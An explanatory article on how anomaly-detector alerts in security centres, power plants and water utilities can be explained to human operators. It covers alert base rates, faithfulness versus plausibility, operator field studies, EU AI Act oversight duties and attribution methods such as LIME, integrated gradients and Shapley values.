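# Explaining Automated Alerts to Human Operators: Fidelity, Readability and Usefulness

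## Automated alerts and the people who answer them

An automated alert is a message that a monitoring program sends to a person when incoming data look abnormal. Water utilities use such programs to monitor pumps and tanks, hospitals to monitor patients' vital signs, banks to monitor payments, and companies to monitor their computer networks, often from a staffed security operations centre. More recently, developers have begun to monitor the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In all these settings a person, here called the operator, has to decide whether to dismiss the alert, investigate it or act on it. The operator may be a security analyst, a control-room engineer, a clinician or a reviewer of AI agents. The first quick decision is triage, which *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues,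 2026) defines as deciding whether an alert is justified or a false positive.

An explanation is anything that accompanies the alert to help with that decision, such as a ranked list of sensors, a chart, or a sentence or two. Its quality can be hard to judge because it can be right about the monitoring program and wrong about the plant, or the reverse. Knowing what the program computes helps show why.

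### From data to alert

The program behind many alerts is an anomaly detector, which holds some model of normal data and scores how far new data depart from it. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set out the steps for industrial control systems, the computers that run water treatment, manufacturing and power. Data come in, typically as a window of recent readings from all the sensors. From the window the detector computes the values it would expect in normal operation. Some detectors predict the next readings from the earlier ones. Others compress the window and reconstruct it, which goes well for patterns common in the training data and badly for unfamiliar ones. The difference between actual and expected values is the residual. A scoring rule condenses the residuals into one number, the anomaly score, and an alert goes out when the score passes a threshold:

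- residual = actual reading − expected reading
- score = g(residuals so far)
- alert if score > threshold

The scoring rule g matters because residuals from different sensors are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues use the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistic that allows for how much each residual usually varies and how the residuals vary together. If the sensors are uncorrelated and their usual error averages zero, the statistic divides each residual by its usual spread, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose a tank level is 15 cm from its expected value where the usual spread is 5 cm, and a flow meter is off by its usual spread. The level sensor contributes 3² = 9 to the score and the flow meter 1, so the level sensor accounts for nine tenths of the score. An attribution is an explanation that gives each input a number for its share of the score. The shares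 are easy to calculate here, but much harder to calculate for a neural network whose inputs interact.

Someone then has to choose the threshold. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) uses a typical rule, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on the training data. This means 5% of the training data exceed the threshold. A system that checked 100,000 windows a day would therefore send about 5,000 alerts daily, even if nothing went wrong and new data resembled the training data.

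The data usually do change after training. Shi and colleagues computed their score from the residuals of five detectors on SWaT, a dataset recorded at a water-treatment testbed, and set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the normal training data. If the data had not changed, about 1% of the normal test data would have exceeded each threshold. The actual share was 78.3% to 80.3% for four of the detectors and 1.3% for the fifth. These results don't identify the physical cause of the shift, but they show that a false-alarm rate fixed in training can be far off later. An operator would have received those alerts, each with an accurate list of deviating sensors, while the plant was operating normally.

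Designers can reduce the number of alerts. *DAICS* (2020), a detector for industrial plants, reports an anomaly only if the error has stayed above its threshold for several consecutive sampling intervals. This keeps sudden but harmless changes in the process from triggering alerts, but it also makes alerts arrive later.

Many security tools use hand-written rules instead of learned models. A rule might specify a pattern of text in network traffic that resembles a known attack, and an alert means that something matched the rule. The operator still has to find out whether anything is wrong, as with an alert based on a model's score.

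### Why most alerts are false

Most automated alerts are false alarms, mainly because real anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 windows a day, of which 10 contain a real anomaly. It detects 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the normal windows. About 100 of its 109 daily alerts are then false, even though most people would call it a very good detector.

- Real alerts: 9
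- False alerts: 0.1% of 99,990, or about 100
- All alerts: about 109
- Share of alerts that are real: 9/109, or about 8%

An operator who spends five minutes on each alert needs about nine hours to review the day's alerts, and roughly 45 minutes of that goes to real anomalies. Catching all 10 anomalies would raise the share of alerts that are real anomalies to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. The absence of an alert is very reliable evidence that a window is normal, since only one of the 99,891 windows without an alert contains an anomaly.

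Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security with Bayes' theorem. Writing I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

Axelsson's hypothetical installation produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the probability that a given record is part of an intrusion is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only about two in three alarms are real. At 100 false alarms a day, the share falls to around 2%. Axelsson believed that operators would then soon learn to ignore every alarm. He assumed the frequencies and ran no experiment to test how operators would respond.

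Later measurements from working security centres are, if anything, worse than he assumed. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one American supercomputing centre collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. Uetz and colleagues counted 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool in one company's network, all triggered by six rules. Each study covers only one site, and Yang and colleagues call their dataset biased because the centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, which makes attacks harder to tell from ordinary use.

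The word "false" also covers several kinds of alert. At the supercomputing centre, at least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what its writer intended but the activity had a legitimate business reason. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from one of the 21 practitioners interviewed, who put the share of false alarms at 99% and added that "we still have to look at them". On further questioning, most of these turned out to be benign triggers. One interviewee described a rule that searches network traffic for "drop table", a database command used in attacks. A customer of his sold a piece of furniture by that name, and every sale set off the alarm.

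Despite all this noise, the alerts still miss attacks. Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks against the network alerts, which could not have revealed 4 of them. A correct alert can also go unanswered. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that before the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed tool detected the malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded analysts resort to blanket suppression rules and skim alerts by the tool's own severity rating. An explanation is useful to analysts this busy mostly when it helps them dismiss an alert quickly and safely.

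### What an operator may be asking

"Why this alert?" can mean at least three things: why did the detector fire, what happened in the system, and what should I do?

The first is about the program. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees complained of commercial tools that give a one-sentence description and keep the logic secret, and one said he could not respect an alarm if he was not told the reason for it. An attribution addresses only this complaint. For example, *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that replaces one sensor's recent history with that sensor's median value from training and recomputes the anomaly score. If the score falls a lot, the sensor becomes a suspect. The paper notes that this result describes how the detector's score responds to changed inputs and does not guarantee anything about physical causes.

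The reason a tool fired can be very different from what happened in the system. The furniture alarm fired because the traffic contained "drop table", and that explanation is complete and correct, but the event behind it was someone buying a table. Most of the questions that analysts described asking themselves were about what happened, such as whether the activity was still going on and what processes were running on the server. To answer them, analysts needed knowledge from outside the alert, such as the customer's working hours. One analyst had been misled when a customer's traffic stopped on Fridays, which turned out to be the customer's day off.

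Most methods for finding root causes identify where an anomaly began but not how it occurred, according to *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), which separates faulty measurements from changes in the mechanism itself. If a pressure reading jumps, the sensor may have failed or the pressure may really have risen. The detector's residual could be identical in both cases, but a failed sensor needs replacing, while a real rise in pressure may require a shutdown.

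A root cause helps answer the third question, what the operator should do, because it indicates what a repair would have to change. It is rarely enough, because the answer also depends on the consequences of stopping, who else knows, and what the operator has authority to do. An analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could only notify customers and had no power to cut a connection, so his practical choice was whether to notify them.

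### Four qualities of an explanation

A fault in a building's ventilation helps separate qualities that people tend to conflate when they call an explanation good. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a real water-flow failure in a variable-air-volume unit, the device that regulates the air supply to one zone of a building. At 11:40 the temperature of the supply water dropped and the anomaly score began to climb. At 12:24 the air flow rose to 1.2 cubic feet per minute, above the detector's expected value of 0.5, presumably because the unit was compensating. The attribution then split most of the blame between the two readings, at 43% and 41%.

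Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the detector computed. If the shares at 12:24 were correct, the explanation had high fidelity, since both readings were abnormal and both raised the score.

Root-cause accuracy is how often explanations identify what went wrong in the monitored system, regardless of what the detector computed. The attribution did poorly here because it gave nearly equal weight to a sign of the failure and one of the failure's later effects. By the paper's criterion, an explanation succeeds if it identifies at least one measurement associated with the fault. This is lenient, and the attribution would probably meet it. The paper's more practical advice is to look at the attributions from the earliest abnormal readings, before the effects have spread.

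Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true. A technician who had replaced several air dampers that year might well have found the air-flow half more convincing. Usefulness is the measured improvement in the operator's decisions or speed when the explanation is shown, which only a trial with technicians could establish. If this technician went to the damper first, the explanation made things worse even though it was faithful.

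The explanation could instead be a sentence, such as "The water supply to this unit has failed," from a program that matches the alert to old repair tickets and has no access to the detector's calculations. In this case, the sentence is right about the cause, easy to believe and probably useful, but it has no fidelity. If a broken air-flow sensor had triggered the detector, the program might have written the same sentence, and the technician would have had no way to notice the mistake.

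Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing two of these qualities. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its training rewards text that resembles what a person would say, but doesn't tie that text to the model's actual computation. The paper is an opinion piece about programs that process language, but the distinction applies directly to automated alerts.

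They argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness using the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and that belief has legal consequences. In this setting, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". The judge would have reason to doubt an implausible explanation but no reason to check a plausible one, and if it is unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that the model never used. They hedge this claim and do not test it experimentally. For alerts, it seems most persuasive when the operator uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the detector, and weaker when the operator can quickly check the plant independently. Researchers also disagree about whether designers should aim for plausibility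 at all.

The error can arise without any intention to mislead. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides an explanation into evidence taken from the model and a human interpretation of that evidence. For example, "Air flow, 41%" is evidence, while "the air flow caused the fault" is an interpretation that can be wrong even when the figure is exact. People make such interpretations out of habit, much as they attribute motives to one another.

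Asking operators whether an explanation looks right will not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users perform better because they trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the odd ones, although none of the highlights shows what the model used. An alert system built this way could improve triage and still point engineers who wanted to repair the detector to the wrong input every time.

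Jacovi and Goldberg ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than requiring it to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case where the two diverge. Such measures would let someone say that a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

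## Deciding what the operator needs to know

What an explanation should contain and how faithful it must be depend on what the operator will do with it. Before computing any explanations, a designer can settle much of this by listing, for each kind of alert, the decisions the operator can make, the time available, the evidence that would change the decision, and the checks the operator can make. Details that could not change a decision or suggest a check only add reading time.

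Which evidence matters depends partly on the cost of mistakes. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treat triage in a security operations centre (SOC) as a choice between escalating an alert and closing it. Let p be the probability that the alert is real. Closing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

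- p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1/11, or about 9%. In the earlier example, about 8% of alerts were real, so an operator who knew nothing else about an alert should close it, but even weak evidence of a real anomaly would reverse the decision. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1% and the operator should escalate by default. An explanation can then change the decision only by justifying closure, which would take evidence about 90 times as common among false alerts as among real ones.

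Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule in simulation, without analysts, and few operators could put a number on either cost. But a designer with even a rough ratio of the two costs can tell whether the explanation mainly needs to help people escalate alerts or close them.

### What "a timely response" implies

The process industry, which includes refineries, chemical plants and power stations, defines an alarm more strictly than most anomaly detectors imply. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, adds that the signal must be meant for the operator, not an engineer or manager, and must indicate a problem.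 A message that a valve has closed in normal operation is therefore not an alarm.

By this definition, a message that calls for no response is not an alarm, however well the system explains it. It belongs in a log or an engineer's weekly report. The word "timely" also limits how long the explanation can be, because the operator has to read it, check it and act before the harm occurs. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes and closing its inlet valve takes eight, the operator has two minutes to read the alert, check it and decide, so even an accurate explanation is useless if it takes three minutes to read.

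ISA describes the alarm system's primary function as notifying operators and supporting their response. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), goes further for alarms that companies rely on to reduce the risk of a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries* counts the operator's response as part of the safety function, along with the sensor and the valve. These alarms need more documentation, training and testing than general ones. It seems companies should also test any explanation shown with such an alarm, since the explanation can change the operator's response.

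Much of the industry also follows EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. According to a forum post, InstrumentationTools' *Alarm system management procedures*, the guide calls for a clear written response procedure for each safety-related alarm. Writing one is practical for a high-level alarm on a tank, because that alarm means much the same thing every time. An anomaly detector can fire on any combination of hundreds of signals, and nobody can write a procedure for every combination. Its explanation therefore has to help the operator find whichever existing procedure applies.

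### Two minutes in a control room

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a unit of the coal-fired power station at Boxberg in Germany. A team of four or five operators monitors the unit around the clock. Control-room operators watch alarms and signal trends on their screens. Field operators inspect and repair equipment on site, and one of them pointed out that a person standing next to an engine may hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room can hear.

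Suppose a detector raises an alert about one of the unit's coal mills, which grind the coal before it burns, and the control-room operator has two minutes. A designer's first list, to be corrected by the operators themselves, might look like this:

| Decision | Evidence that would change it | Check available in two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the alert | The readings fit a start-up or a change in coal quality | Look at the plant's current operating state |
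| Send a field operator | Several signals from the same machine are abnormal | Open the trends for those signals and read recent alarms |
| Reduce the load or stop the mill | A reading is approaching a safety limit | Compare the trend with the limit |

The operator first has to decide whether to send someone, where to send them, and whether the mill can keep running in the meantime. Finding the root cause is not on the list because it takes longer than two minutes and someone will probably have to stand next to the mill to do it. A suitable explanation might be "Mill 3: motor current 20% above expected and rising for six minutes; no start-up in progress." Each part is relevant to a row of the table. A ranking of forty sensors would contain more information about the detector but be less useful to this operator.

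The message also has to contain the evidence itself. At Boxberg, an operator who wants to compare a reading with its configured limits has to look them up in another part of the control system, which Dix and colleagues call cumbersome. If the explanation were only "check the motor current against its limits", the operator would spend much of the two minutes doing that.

### Twenty minutes in a security centre

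A security analyst with twenty minutes can make more use of pointers. Suppose a computer inside a company's network starts contacting hundreds of others. This could be an intruder looking for a way into other machines, or the company's own vulnerability scanner, which checks machines for known weaknesses. The analyst can close the alert, escalate it, ask for a change to the rule that raised it or, if authorized, disconnect the computer.

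Most of the information that would change the analyst's decision is about the computer. If the asset database, which records what each machine is for and who owns it, lists a scanner with a scan scheduled for that hour, the analyst can close the alert. If it lists an accountant's laptop, disconnecting it becomes a serious option. The analyst can also read the logs, look up earlier tickets and ask colleagues, but these checks take very different amounts of time. The database lookup might take one minute and be enough to decide, while reading two thousand log entries could take all twenty minutes the analyst has and still leave them unsure.

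The explanation should therefore list the checks in a sensible order, and ideally the system should run the quickest ones itself. "Source address belongs to the vulnerability scanner; scan scheduled for 14:00" would let the analyst close this alert after one confirming check. "High number of connections" would be faithful to the rule, but the analyst could have guessed it from the alert's name.

### What analysts could explain in practice

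Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well analysts find this kind of information. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at one working security centre in German-speaking Europe six cases from the centre's own records. The cases were several weeks old, so that nobody would remember them, and contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. For each case, the analysts had to say whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. They had 30 minutes for all six and could use their usual log platform and asset database, but not AI tools or help from colleagues.

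Three reviewers then judged the explanations. They accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood why the verdict was right, or if it would help another analyst. They rejected "This is suspicious" and any explanation given with a wrong verdict. The analysts' verdicts were right in 60 of 72 cases (83%). Of the 57 explanations given with a right verdict, the reviewers accepted 22 (39%). Across all 72 cases, the analysts gave both a right verdict and an accepted explanation 31% of the time.

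| What raised the alert | Cause on record | Right verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scan from an internal machine | Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Outgoing connections | Traffic allowed by a firewall rule for developers | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a server that controls malware | Real threat, blocked | 9 | 5 |
| Web traffic to a Microsoft test address | Routine Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
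| Repeated transmissions inside the network | Unstable Wi-Fi | 9 | 3 |
| Suspicious script on a computer | Real threat, quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The explanations in the table add up to 23, one more than the published total, which makes no practical difference. More seriously, Moosmann and colleagues label the Microsoft case a false alarm, but according to a footnote, the machine should never have sent this traffic, which would make the alarm true. If the footnote is right, only three analysts judged the case correctly and the overall score falls from 83% to 75%.

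The verdict score should also be compared with a baseline. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called everything false would have scored 67%. The participants did more than that, since they recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 attempts. But triage accuracy alone is a weak test of whether someone has understood an alert, because an operator can be right fairly often without knowing what happened, and more often still where nearly all alerts are false.

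An automatic explanation can fail by merely rewording the alert, as some of the analysts' wrong explanations did. Some analysts repeated the alert's name, such as "Suspected Botnet". For the script, some wrote that the security software had recognised it as malicious, which is true but would apply to any alert from that software. A better answer noted that the script had come from the Edge web browser, which was a reason to suspect this script in particular.

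The scan and the developer traffic show how context helps analysts explain an alarm. Eight of the twelve analysts explained the scan, using the scanner's identifier and its entry in the asset database. Only one explained the developer traffic, which required knowing that a company rule explicitly allowed it. That analyst answered "developer test", which one of the three reviewers initially rejected as too vague. Eleven of the twelve still judged the developer traffic alarm correctly, and some confirmed that they had relied on a feeling that the traffic looked normal.

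Afterwards, participants often complained of missing information. Nearly all of it, such as the role of a machine or the owner of an address, was in the logs or the asset database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how the centre organises and presents its data, and recommend putting facts about machines, business processes and recent changes directly into the alert. This is plausible, and analysts elsewhere have also complained of needing knowledge from outside the alert. But every participant used the same display, so the study cannot show that a better one would have produced better explanations.

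Other causes are possible. The analysts had about five minutes per case, and most said this was too short. In an earlier experiment by Kersten and colleagues, four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert, although they had to think aloud, which probably slowed them down. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 12 analysts may have understood a case but described it badly. The analysts also worked alone, while 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure.

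There is even less evidence on what made some analysts better. Moosmann and colleagues report that the three best analysts compared several log fields with the asset database and searched for related events, and that experience and confidence did not predict good explanations. One analyst finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and did not look at details such as addresses and domains. But two of the best three gave only two correct explanations each, no more than several of their colleagues, so the contrast in method may be less clear than this suggests.

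Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to other centres. They chose the six cases by hand, and four of the participants had been security analysts for less than six months. A centre with more experienced staff, or one whose alerts already include each machine's role, might get very different results. For a designer, the method is more useful than the 39% figure. Repeating the exercise with a centre's own past alerts would show which facts its analysts fail to find, which are good candidates for the explanation.

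### Five forms of explanation

Once the designer knows which facts matter, they must choose how to present them. Dix and colleagues, at the engineering company ABB and the plant's operator, LEAG, built a dashboard for the Boxberg unit that explains alerts from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The dashboard combines five forms of explanation, which can support different decisions.

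Signal contributions help the operator decide where to send someone. The dashboard adds up each sensor's reconstruction error over the period of the anomaly and shows the totals as shares of a ring chart. If most of the error comes from one pump, the field operator can start there. A sensor with a large share may still be measuring an effect of the fault, as with the ventilation unit, so the chart is more useful for narrowing the search than for identifying the cause.

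To decide whether an alert is worth pursuing, the operator needs to see how abnormal the readings are. The dashboard plots each signal against the network's reconstruction of it, which stands in for normal operation. A gap that is small or already closing may justify waiting, but a widening one may not. The reconstruction only approximates normal operation, because the network computes it from the abnormal readings. Dix and colleagues use it because it requires no extra computation, whereas a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense would search for the smallest change in the readings that would make the detector call them normal.

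Similar past cases can help an operator choose a repair. The dashboard groups anomalies that have similar patterns of error across all sensors. If a similar anomaly two weeks ago turned out to be a clogged mill, a clog is a reasonable first guess today. This only helps if the plant has had the fault before and someone investigated it and recorded the result. It can also mislead, because a failed sensor and a real fault may produce the same error pattern.

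The dashboard also lists the control system's ordinary alarms from the same period. Dix and colleagues doubted that this would add anything, since operators already have those alarms on other screens, but the operators disagreed. Finding the relevant alarms by hand takes time, and each one comes with a title and description that can help an operator decide how to respond. However, alarms that occur at the same time may have different causes.

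Text is mainly useful for passing a decision on to someone else. The dashboard fills in a template according to fixed rules. For instance, it describes an anomaly score above the 75th percentile as "very high". Such wording can leave out a lot of detail. If the percentile refers to past anomalies, one in four of them would also have been called "very high". A simpler addition translates the plant's equipment codes into plain language. Experienced control-room staff can read the codes, but a young field operator on the way to a repair may not be able to.

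Dix and colleagues presented the dashboard to the plant's operators at a training day in September 2023, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each to evaluate it. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with 40 years at the plant. They rated each element from 0, "not helpful at all", to 4, "absolutely helpful". All five gave signal contributions the highest rating, because these would help them direct the field operator. Most rated the comparison of actual and normal trends "absolutely helpful", and the related alarms also scored well. Dix and colleagues added the text summary and the decoded equipment names afterwards, in response to the operators' suggestions, so the operators never rated them.

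The operators agreed that the system should alert them but never intervene by itself. They were more worried about buttons for confirming or rejecting an alert, which would supply data for retraining the detector. A "chronic dissenter" who always clicked "object" could cause the retrained detector to stop reporting real anomalies. Operators might also attach conflicting notes to the same anomaly, and a colleague facing a similar case later would have to work out which to believe.

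These ratings are good evidence only of what five people wanted. The dashboard ran on exported data, not in the live plant, and nobody measured whether it helped operators find faults faster or dismiss false alarms more accurately, which would take a controlled trial. The researchers who built the dashboard also conducted the interviews, which may have made the operators more generous. The operators' reasons are more persuasive than their scores because they describe specific searches and comparisons that the operators currently do by hand.

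The dashboard came out of a larger project, EXPLAIN, which ended in May 2025. According to ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary from the research programme behind EXPLAIN, the project produced a guidebook that matches industrial problems to suitable forms of explanation. Starting with the operator's problem and then choosing the technique is probably the right order, though there is still little evidence for particular matches.

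### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act adds legal requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or have them developed) to make them transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also describe to deployers, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output.

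Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 14, the provider has to enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
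- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Neither article prescribes a form of explanation or a level of fidelity. A provider could perhaps satisfy the duty on interpretation with signal contributions, past cases or good training. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the duty on automation bias as a requirement to enable awareness of the bias. An operator can be aware of a bias and still act on it, so a provider could meet this duty without measuring how often operators accept a wrong alert.

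None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review notes that these systems include AI used in critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028.

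Whether a plant monitor counts as high-risk may depend on whether it is a "safety component", a term the Digital Omnibus narrows. The regulation's recitals apply the term to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. They exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as assisting users or optimising performance. A coal-mill monitor sold to prevent fires might therefore fall under Articles 13 and 14, while a nearly identical one sold to save energy might not.

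## Computing which inputs raised the score

The signal contributions that the Boxberg operators rated highest are a form of attribution. When a score depends on how the readings combine, attribution methods can divide it among the readings differently, even if each method is correctly calculated.

Two sensors are enough to show the problem. Suppose they measure the levels in two connected tanks, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8. Both are standardised, so each reads 0 on average with a usual spread of 1. An alert arrives when they read (2, 0). For two standardised sensors with correlation r, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

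- score = (x₁² − 2r·x₁·x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

which here comes to 4/0.36 = 11.11. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, describe a common threshold, the 97.5th percentile of the scores that normally distributed data would produce. For two sensors this is 7.38, so (2, 0) triggers an alert. A reading of (2, 2) would score only 4.44, although sensor 2 would then be further from its average, because the two sensors would agree.

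The disagreement between the two sensor readings raised the score. The readings fit either of two faults. Sensor 1's reading may have jumped while both tanks stayed at their average level, or both levels may have risen while sensor 2 was stuck at zero.

### Ranking inputs by reconstruction error

The cheapest method works for detectors such as autoencoders, whose score is usually the sum of the squared reconstruction errors:

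- contribution of input i = (actual reading i − reconstructed reading i)²

The detector already produces these errors, so ranking the inputs by them takes no extra computation. This ranking works only for detectors whose score splits into a separate error for each input.

A normal input can also have a large reconstruction error because an input that usually correlates with it has gone wrong, as Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*. For the two tanks, the simplest autoencoder is a linear one that compresses each pair of readings to a single number, and it learns in effect to store their average. It reconstructs (2, 0) as (1, 1). Each sensor then has a squared error of 1, so the sensors tie in the ranking whichever one has failed.

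### Gradients and local linear models

A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one reading changed slightly and the others stayed the same:

- contribution of input i = ∂score/∂xᵢ

Computing the gradient requires a differentiable detector, which most neural networks are, and takes roughly as long as running the detector a few times. At (2, 0) the gradient of the Mahalanobis score is 11.11 for sensor 1 and −8.89 for sensor 2. (The score itself is also 11.11, by coincidence.) The negative sign means that a slightly higher reading from sensor 2 would lower the score, which is a useful hint that sensor 2 may be reading too low. However, the gradient only describes very small changes around the flagged reading.

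Some detectors don't give access to gradients, for instance because a vendor sells them as a sealed product. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets around this by running the detector on many slight variations of the flagged data and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores, with more weight on the closest variations:

- choose c and the weights wᵢ to minimise the sum, over all variations z, of closeness(z) × [score(z) − c − Σ wᵢzᵢ]²

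The weights wᵢ are the explanation. Computing them requires running the detector once per variation, often several hundred times or more. For the two tanks, variations spread evenly around (2, 0) give the same numbers as the gradient. With a hundred correlated sensors, most random variations are combinations of readings that the plant would never produce, and the fitted weights depend partly on how the detector scores those combinations.

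Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, raise a more basic objection to LIME for detectors that predict one quantity from others. In their example, a detector predicts a building's energy consumption from measurements such as temperature and humidity, and raises an alert when actual consumption is far from the prediction. Applied to the prediction, LIME shows which inputs the prediction depends on, but it gives the same result whether the building used the predicted amount of energy or twice as much. Applying LIME to the difference between prediction and consumption doesn't help, because subtracting a fixed number leaves every slope unchanged. Squaring the difference multiplies every slope by the same number, so the ranking of the inputs stays the same. Idé and Abe make the same objection to Shapley values and integrated gradients, the next two methods.

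Likelihood compensation searches for the correction to each input that would make the observed consumption most likely. It only requires the ability to run the model, not the training data or a baseline. A large correction to the temperature would be a reason to check the thermometer.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with an average along a path. The path starts at a baseline b, a set of readings that someone has chosen as normal, and runs in a straight line to the flagged readings x:

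- contribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂score/∂xᵢ along the path

The contributions add up to the whole rise in the score from b to x. The method needs a differentiable detector and a baseline, and it requires computing one gradient per step along the path. A modern computer can usually do 50 steps within seconds.

The obvious baseline for the two tanks is their average, (0, 0). Sensor 1 then gets 11.11. The formula multiplies each sensor's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. For sensor 2 that distance is zero, so it gets exactly 0 and the hint in the gradient is lost.

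### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For an alert, the inputs are the players and the anomaly score is the payoff. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much each raises the score when it joins. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over every possible order:

- φᵢ = Σ over all groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

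Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S), the characteristic function, is the score when only the inputs in S are present. With two sensors there are only two orders, so the formula reduces to

- φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

and likewise for sensor 2. The values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no inputs present.

An exact calculation needs the score for every possible group of inputs. For the 51 sensors and actuators in the SWaT water-treatment data there are about 2.3 quadrillion groups, and a computer that scored a million a second would need about 70 years. Practical methods, such as kernel SHAP, sample some of the groups. Takeishi and Kawahara use 2,048 samples plus two per input, or 2,150 for 51 inputs. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove a shortcut that needs no sampling,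 provided that the mean μ stands in for each absent input:

- φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)·ωⱼₖ

The numbers ωⱼₖ are the entries of the inverse covariance matrix. The detector already uses them to compute the score, so the Shapley values require little extra computation.

Defining "absent" is harder. A detector built for two sensors generally cannot run on one, so the missing reading has to be replaced with some value, such as the mean. The Mahalanobis distance can also be computed from the remaining sensor alone.

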